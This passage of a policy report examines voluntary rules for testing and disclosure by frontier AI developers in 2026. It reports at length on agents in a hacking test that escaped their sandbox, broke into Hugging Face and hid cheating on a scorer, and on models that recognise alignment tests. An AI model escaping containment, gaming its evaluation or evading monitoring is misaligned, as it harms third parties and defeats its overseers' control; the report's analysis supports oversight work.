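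However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot explain why the three best-known developers have them. The companies' actions are also hard to credit to the 2026 accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they were already taking some of its steps or had already promised to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. One would hope for such a costly decision from a safety agreement, but OpenAI made it without one, when it was already under pressure because its models had hacked other organisations.

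The promises did not prevent those hacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised in 2023 to test their models for dangerous cyber abilities. They did, and some of the models then got out of the test environments. None of the 30 questions that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments concerns keeping a model contained during a test. The companies added a promise about unintended hacking in 2026, after it had happened. Nuclear operators and airlines also acted only after a disaster, but they then set up INPO and CAST to apply the lessons. The AI companies have so far addressed the problem in one sentence of the accord and left each signatory to apply it.

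Supporters see the accord as a reasonable beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks it is intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can be the same in countries whose laws differ. These are good arguments for starting with promises while nobody is sure which precautions work, but they are weaker in the fourth year of promises, particularly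 for simple steps such as appointing someone to be responsible for risk.

Critics doubt that promises can work without penalties. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, questions putting "so much faith in self-policing" when more capable models could do more damage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who signed, said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

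The critics can also point to Trump's promise on the day never to "stifle" AI and his rejection of calls for guardrails. Duball notes that Johnson, whose chamber would have to pass any law, told reporters that developments in AI had made obsolete an earlier House report on how to legislate. Biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines in the 1970s partly because they expected Congress to regulate them if they didn't. The accord's signatories, by contrast, had the president's word that he would not regulate them, although the Democrats' victory in the midterms has since made a federal law somewhat more likely.

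The promises seem to have changed what companies publish more than what they do. Frameworks spread quickly once companies had publicly promised them by a deadline, and without those frameworks the California law would probably look different. Nobody has yet documented a case of a joint promise leading a developer to delay or withhold a model. Such a case might exist, since companies don't usually announce the launches they decide against, but a developer that held back a model to keep a promise would have good reason to say so.

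The December and January deadlines will not settle the matter either. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, so most of the six will probably do it, just as nearly all geneticists complied with a statement against experiments they had no plans to do. A more informative test will be whether they add things their frameworks previously left out. All six were among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, and five of them mentioned no executive responsible for risk. At least one must also have been among the seven that described no role for internal auditors, which the accord now requires.

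## Who could set common rules for testing frontier models?

The six companies in the White House accord are each supposed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, but they have not agreed what the auditors should test. One auditor might spend a month trying to get a model to design a virus while another mostly reads the company's paperwork, and nobody could compare their reports. A common rule would have to specify which models to test, for which dangers, when, with what access, and by whom, as well as what result obliges a company to act.

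Timing matters because a model can do harm before customers use it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test.

What a tester can find out depends largely on their access to the model. A tester with an ordinary customer account can only send prompts and read the replies. If the model doesn't explain how to grow a virus, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would show which is true. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

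Deep access also creates a security risk, since any outsider who can reach a model's weights might leak them. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that matches types of access to the security risks they create. A common rule could similarly match access to risk, for instance by letting evaluators examine the weights only on the developer's premises.

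### A partly agreed threshold for biological weapons

Developers have come closest to a shared rule on biological weapons. When the Frontier Model Forum published its biosafety brief in May 2025, several members already had a threshold at roughly the point where a model gives real help to a non-expert. In OpenAI's framework, the threshold was "meaningful" help that would let a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's was significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's was helping a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties.

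The companies had therefore more or less agreed which danger to test for, but not how much help is too much or what to compare it with. OpenAI measured help against the tools available in 2021. Other companies compare a new model with whatever people can already get, including competitors' models. If each new model is slightly more helpful to a would-be terrorist than the last, one will eventually cross the line when compared with 2021 tools, even though every model may stay below it when compared with its immediate predecessor.

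Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for requiring them. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had proof that its model would help a novice. Taking precautions without proof is sensible when the possible harm is so large, but each company still decides for itself how much testing is enough to rule out that a model has crossed its threshold.

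In its later report on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that companies typically test in two stages, first measuring what a model can do and then checking whether the safeguards work. Outside assessors can help with both, but only "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is. The Forum has thus helped word a rule but left companies to decide who does the testing and what happens afterward.

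### The companies' own standards authority

When OpenAI confirmed the joint work on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it acknowledged that the plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. Hassabis published the proposal in July 2026. In June the Trump administration had created a voluntary review of up to 30 days for the models best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the review gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Yet the administration had also used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call".

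Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* sets out in some detail most of the rules a testing body would need. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the thresholds would be exempt. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. Industry would provide most of the money, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board.

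Companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Hassabis would allow up to 30 days for testing, so a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still say it had taken part. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Only a government could impose that requirement, which would give a failed test consequences.

For a few weeks, the US government seemed interested in setting common rules. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to go further and create a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the White House's draft order stalled,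 partly because the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed new rules. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

Li Jia (李佳) gives the fullest account of what they then planned in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information. The authority would support outside testing before deployment and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. Members of the working group had discussed candidates to lead it, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul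 Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, how to divide the work with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre (CAISI), or who could join. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for the work ahead. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out.

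This plan is much weaker than what Hassabis proposed in July. It no longer has a federal supervisor, at least for now, and so has no route to making a pass compulsory. It could still be useful, because clarifying old promises would address the main complaint of the researchers who scored them, and certifying auditors could stop companies from hiring ones who know little about AI. But the authority does not appear to have launched by early December, so the six signatories of the accord may choose their auditors before there is anyone to certify them.

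A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. The warning is fair, because three of the Forum's four founders also back the new authority. The authority will have contributed something if it publishes a test procedure that its founders find inconvenient.

### Terms written by the evaluators

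The AI Evaluator Forum is a group for organisations that test AI from outside. In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all called for companies to embed outside evaluators, meaning that the evaluators would work inside the company alongside its staff. The Forum answered on 18 September with an open letter that more than 100 people signed, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

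1. Evaluators should be independent. A developer should not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish their findings. The company may remove only certain sensitive material, and only within a time limit.
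4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should be secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

These conditions are much more precise than the accord's single reference to an external auditor or evaluator. For example, an outsider could check whether a company had let evaluators speak to its board. The fifth condition also avoids the weakness of the European code, because one can check whether a company has met the standard of "the same as your own risk team".

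The first condition still allows a developer to pay its evaluators, as companies pay their accountants. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Developers had done 68 per cent of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in the rest, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A flat fee is less corrupting than a payment for favourable results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. A common fund that all developers paid into would weaken this incentive, because no single company could cut off a critical evaluator's funding.

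The letter describes who should test and on what terms, but not which result should stop a launch. Its signatories signed as individuals, so it doesn't bind their employers. The Forum has a written standard, AEF-1, which it says has early adopters. The Forum also links to work by the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

Evaluators could turn these terms into a rule by refusing to work on worse ones. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and the accord has just given six companies a deadline for hiring an auditor. But it does not say what kind of firm qualifies. A company that dislikes the terms could hire a large accountancy firm instead, much as a buyer of DNA can look for a seller that doesn't screen orders.

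### What researchers have proposed

MLCommons is the closest AI has to a working technical consortium. Its members include chipmakers, software companies and universities. It is best known for standard tests of how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime and self-harm. Testers send the chatbot thousands of prompts and grade it from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. Developers can practise on one set of prompts while MLCommons keeps another hidden, so they cannot simply train a model on the answers.

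AILuminate shows that competitors and academics can agree on the details of a safety test, though on a relatively easy subject. It checks what a chatbot writes in reply to a user, whereas the worst risks from frontier models come from what they can do with tools and time, such as breaking into a network. A company that does badly on AILuminate can also usually fix the problem with more training, so the test places little burden on it.

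Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). Developers and outside evaluators would form a single body to coordinate both the tests and the response to a dangerous result. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators were not dividing the work sensibly, and that both evaluators and companies had bad incentives. Nobody seems to have set up such a body. Developers belong to the Standards Authority and evaluators to the AI Evaluator Forum, and each group has so far drafted its own terms.

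In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The panel's scientists review the evidence and state what most of them accept and how confident they are. A panel of AI researchers could do something similar for testing, for example by judging how well a virology exam score predicts what someone could do in a laboratory. That judgement would carry more weight than a company's view of its own tests.

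Speed is one difficulty. The climate panel takes about six years over each full assessment, and AI developers would replace their models many times in that period. Independence is another, because many leading AI researchers work for the companies, including some who left universities to do so. NeurIPS could set conditions for publication, as the medical editors did effectively, and refuse papers that report a safety test without describing how the researchers ran it. This would probably improve academic work more than it would improve the companies' own testing.

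### What government institutes can do

Government testers do not need the companies' fees and can handle secret information about weapons. Britain's AISI also has staff recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let AISI test models before deployment. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release.

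AISI relies on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. It might worry about losing that access if it wrote demanding standards, although a company that shut it out after a bad result would be under pressure to explain why.

National institutes also have an international network, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Members have run joint tests, partly to learn how much differences in method change the results. The network could be a good place to write common procedures, but it cannot make developers use them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships for standards work: the countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, a group that includes both the United States and China, and one open to all. The Seoul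 signatories would probably agree fastest, but they do not include China, whose companies make many of the best open-weight models.

Members of Congress disagree about who should do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff could use them. This would require many more testers than CAISI seems to have. The other two bills would rely on independent organisations. If either passed, the voluntary terms that some bodies now write for evaluators would have a good chance of becoming law.

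### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A common test has little value if companies ignore the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for evidence that they respond. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and picked out 211 that were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and concerned a danger that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

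For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be public and concrete, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to say that the finding had prompted it. Some kind of government policy response followed 40 of the 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

The 86 per cent is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A company may fix a flaw quietly, because announcing the fix would reveal the flaw to attackers or to people suing the company. It may also fix the flaw in its next model without crediting the outsider who found it. Stephen Casper, one of the four researchers, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and so already favoured stronger outside testing. But the companies could have removed most of the doubt by adding a sentence to a system card,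 and in 25 cases they did document a response.

The researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in industries such as transport and finance. In American aviation, for example, when accident investigators make a recommendation, the transport secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting it. The investigators cannot force anyone to accept their advice, but the reply confirms that it was received. A consortium could adopt the same rule for AI evaluations with very little burden on its members. The rule would also make a better study possible, because a missing reply would then count as a breach.

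### Why a test is harder to standardise than a file format

A test of a frontier model gives much less certain results than a check of a genomic file format, and it goes out of date quickly. A laboratory that adopts a genomic file format can check at once that its files open on someone else's computer, and the format will still work in ten years.

Tests become less useful partly because models get too good at them. When researchers introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's best model at the time scored about 44 per cent. Once a model has beaten the experts, a higher score adds little information about the danger. Tests also become less useful when their questions leak into training data, because a model can then score well by having seen the answers. Hassabis suggests updating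 the tests every three months or so, and wants the standards body eventually to write tests that are kept secret from developers. That would be expensive, but a fixed, published test would soon stop providing useful information.

Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

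1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18 per cent for ten attempts and 87 per cent for a hundred. An auditor who allows ten attempts will probably report that the model cannot do it. An auditor who allows a hundred will probably report that it can. Both have tested the same model honestly.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task. If it succeeds 3 per cent of the time, it will fail a hundred attempts in a row in about one in twenty such tests, and criminals may make far more than a hundred attempts. The tools a model is given matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and just asked it questions. Today's models work as agents that can run software for hours, so a tester who only asks questions will miss much of what they can do.

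The third problem, which has no equivalent in genomics, is that models can recognise tests. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it does not suspect one.

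The figure comes from one model, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Awareness of being tested also matters less for tests of ability, although a model could in principle underperform on purpose. But it badly weakens the most reassuring kind of result, in which a model has an opportunity to misbehave and does not take it. Testers look in a model's visible reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but AISI also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without such reasoning.

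Formal standards bodies are poorly suited to setting rules for tests that change so quickly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from an Oxford research group, concludes that existing international standards are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and are not updated fast enough. It recommends combining the standards' systematic approach with the more specific methods in companies' safety frameworks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an accredited American committee that has started work on a standard for managing frontier risks. The committee will probably do better with lasting rules, such as who in a company must approve a launch, than with the tests themselves.

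### What a consortium could fix now

A consortium could start with how testers report their work. Every report could state the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available, whether the safeguards were on, how long the testers had, and who paid them. Readers could then see that two auditors who got different results, one after ten attempts and the other after a hundred, had not really disagreed. Like a file format, a reporting standard takes little effort to follow and makes everyone's results more useful. It also would not go out of date with each new model.

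It could also have two teams test the same model separately before basing a rule on their results. Medical laboratories routinely analyse identical samples to see whether they get the same answer. If two competent teams reach opposite conclusions about a model, the procedure is not ready to be used in launch decisions. Rules on access, conflicts of interest and deadlines for replying to findings also need no new science. The evaluators have already drafted much of the text, and the companies would mainly have to give up some control.

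The trigger for action is harder to set, because nobody yet knows how to convert a test score into a probability of harm. The biological threshold depends on whether a model would help a novice, which can be tested directly by putting novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this with 153 people, who attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the Internet, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet models of that generation were already outscoring experts on the virology exam. Either the exam overstated the danger or the novices did not know how to use the help.

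The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with models far weaker than today's. A consortium that waited for such a trial before each launch would always be judging last year's model. Until researchers find a faster measure that predicts the results of such trials, any numerical threshold will be partly a guess, and members would have to agree in advance to follow it even if it blocked one of their launches. Testing for misbehaviour also needs new methods, because a longer or stricter version of the same test will not help if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

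## What could developers agree to disclose, and to whom?

A developer could follow an agreed test procedure exactly and tell nobody the result, so common rules for testing also need rules for disclosure. A developer could disclose results to the public, experts it has vetted, other developers or a government.

| Information | Who gains | What could go wrong | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Customers and lawmakers, who can compare models | A high score shows criminals which model to use | The public in most cases, experts for details about weapons |
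| Test methods | Other testers, who can repeat the work | Developers can train a model on the questions | The public for the outline, experts for the questions |
| Safeguards | Other developers, who can copy what works | Attackers learn what they have to get round | The public for which safeguards exist, developers for how they work |
| Incidents | Victims, and developers with the same flaw | Attackers copy the method before anyone fixes it | Victims and governments at once, the public after the repair |
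| Abilities of unreleased models | Governments, which can prepare | Rivals learn a company's plans | Governments and outside evaluators |

Every audience for a disclosure has drawbacks. A company may fear that a regulator will punish it for being frank, and a spy agency that learns of a model's hacking abilities may want to use them. Other developers can make the best technical use of a warning, but they are rivals, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Few outside experts know enough to judge the evidence, and some of them have worked for the companies. Publication informs criminals too, but it is the only way to reach everyone a model might harm.

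### Three tiers for biological tests

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum suggested sorting information from biological safety tests into three tiers. Companies would publish some of it, share some only within networks of trusted experts, and keep the rest private. The Forum wanted to weigh the benefits of openness against two dangers. An information hazard is a fact that helps someone do harm, such as a missing step in a laboratory method. An attention hazard is an announcement that alerts people to a weapon they had overlooked, even without giving instructions.

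If a model outscores virologists on an exam, its developer might publish the score, show experts the questions on which the model did best, and keep the answers to itself. But if the developer alone decides what to restrict, it could hide an embarrassing result, say it was protecting the public, and leave outsiders unaware that the result existed. The NIH avoids this problem with restricted genomic data because the scientists who collected the data usually don't decide who sees it. An AI consortium could publish a list of every test, including those with restricted results, and let a few cleared outsiders check the reasons for each restriction.

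### What the companies already share with each other

*FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. They can report flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", including skill at hacking and the ability to act without human direction. Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. Without that limit, a company that explained a flaw might help a rival build a better product.

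Members had shared all three kinds of information by February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. For example, they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum has since said that the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it has not said how many reports members made or identified a flaw that a member fixed. The agreement is meant to keep some information secret, but publishing a yearly count of reports and repairs would not help attackers and would show whether the companies use the agreement much.

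The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published that May, separates three activities that people often confuse:

- *Information sharing* goes on all the time and in every direction. Companies, researchers and governments swap what they know in order to prevent harm, usually by choice.
- *Incident reporting* starts when an event crosses a defined threshold. The company then notifies an authority, usually because a law says it must.
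- *Incident response* is the work of stopping the harm and repairing the damage, mostly by the company's own staff and often in a hurry.

A rule that suits one of these can damage another. For example, if telling a competitor about a near miss created a legal duty to report it, companies would tell competitors less. The Forum therefore wants the law to cover a narrow set of clearly defined incidents, and voluntary channels to handle near misses and early warnings. This argument has some merit, since pilots report their mistakes more freely when they don't expect punishment. But the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they benefit from a narrow definition whether or not it makes anyone safer.

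### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI measured how well its models could hack by giving AI agents the 898 problems in a test called ExploitGym. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that was connected to the internet.

The trouble had begun weeks earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used the program to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed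 the holes it knew about, told JFrog about one of them on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

The agents soon found another way out. Between 10 and 13 July they used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had already gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. It found the connection on 20 July after another internal alert, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public on 21 July.

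More details came out over the next five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies had demanded a fuller account. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Its staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own.

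*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains how the independent work changed the account of the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents, which other developers would need to judge whether their own tests could go wrong in the same way.

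OpenAI had a large part in setting the terms of the reviewers' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent a total of six days at the company and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had unusually good access, receiving about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could explain what the agents did but not why the company had carried on after the warnings in May and June. OpenAI's own documents differ slightly about those warnings. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

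### What a common rule would have changed

A deadline for public disclosure would have made little difference, because OpenAI told the public a day after it found the connection. The most useful information was eight weeks old by then.

If the Forum's members had promised to tell each other within three days whenever a model reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, OpenAI would have owed them a report by about the end of May, six weeks before the break-in. The biggest benefit might have been inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to write the report and someone senior would probably have had to approve it. The leaders who dealt with the Artifactory failure in July did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen some of that activity in May. Other companies might also have checked their own sandboxes sooner. Anthropic and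 Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI was already free to warn the other Forum members. The 2025 agreement lets members share information about hacking and models that act on their own, which seems to include the events of May. But nothing in the Forum's description requires members to share, and neither OpenAI nor the Forum has said publicly whether OpenAI warned them.

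The wording of the reporting trigger would matter a lot. Staff who looked into the June alert saw much of what was happening but decided it was not serious enough to stop the test. A duty to report "serious" incidents would have depended on the same judgement. It is much easier to establish whether a model reached the internet. The duty to report also should not depend on the kind of incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models pursuing a task in ways nobody wanted. Staff might not have reported the break-in in the first few days under a rule about misbehaving models.

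A separate duty to warn outsiders could have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had used six exposed Hugging Face logins to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Even so, Hugging Face would have been more alert in July, and would have had an obvious suspect, if OpenAI had traced the May activity at the time and told the company about it.

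The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive supports this warning. A developer could instead file two reports, one within days on what its model did and whom it affected, and another a month or two later on the causes. Not every incident needs a full investigation. METR had found dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder, and proposes that developers log all such cases but investigate only the worst in depth.

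Reporting alone would not have stopped the agents. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A consortium could also standardise incident-response rules like these.

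### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any part outsiders played. The developer chooses the tests. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), though a company that made no such assessment would have nothing to summarise.

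Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. For more urgent dangers, the limit is 24 hours, according to Fisher Phillips. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers stolen weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

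*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. Nobody was hurt. The deception category arguably applied, since the agents tampered with records of their own actions, but they seem to have done this mainly to fool the scorer.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It said the law should cover models in training or testing, and incidents in which a model's conduct "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. These changes would probably have required a report on the July attack. The escape in May was the best chance to prevent that attack, but the changes might well not have covered it, because the agents mostly got round OpenAI's own controls.

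New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar pattern but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

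Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories give the European AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they release it. They publish a summary only where that would help reduce the risk. They also report serious incidents in stages, with the first notice due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, therefore says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a commercial product, so it is not entirely clear whether the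 rules apply.

The most detailed study of the Californian law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led with twelve co-writers. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. After a year, much of the checking system still has to be built. The study leaves open how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The study offers guidance to officials more than it measures how well companies comply, and two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. But the Hugging Face case supports its concern about incident reporting.

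The public will learn little from the Californian reports because state law exempts them from public records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed, and the emergency office will start publishing a report on the incidents in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025).

### What is left for voluntary rules

The largest gap in these laws is in their coverage of events during training and testing that hurt nobody. The laws were written mainly for disasters and released models, but the most informative warnings of 2026 came from models that no customer could use. A consortium could define such events, set a deadline for reporting them and decide who receives the reports, without waiting for a legislature.

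The laws also do little to help developers learn from each other, because reports to California or EU authorities do not automatically reach other companies running the same software. The Forum already has a secure channel and a legal agreement that permits members to share this information, but it would need to make sharing mandatory and admit more companies, such as xAI and the Chinese developers. In February 2026, it said it planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

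Companies still decide which tests to run and can largely choose how to describe them. California can punish a developer for lying about catastrophic risk, but a developer can legally give a true report of a flattering test and leave out a less flattering one.

### Why genome data were easier to check

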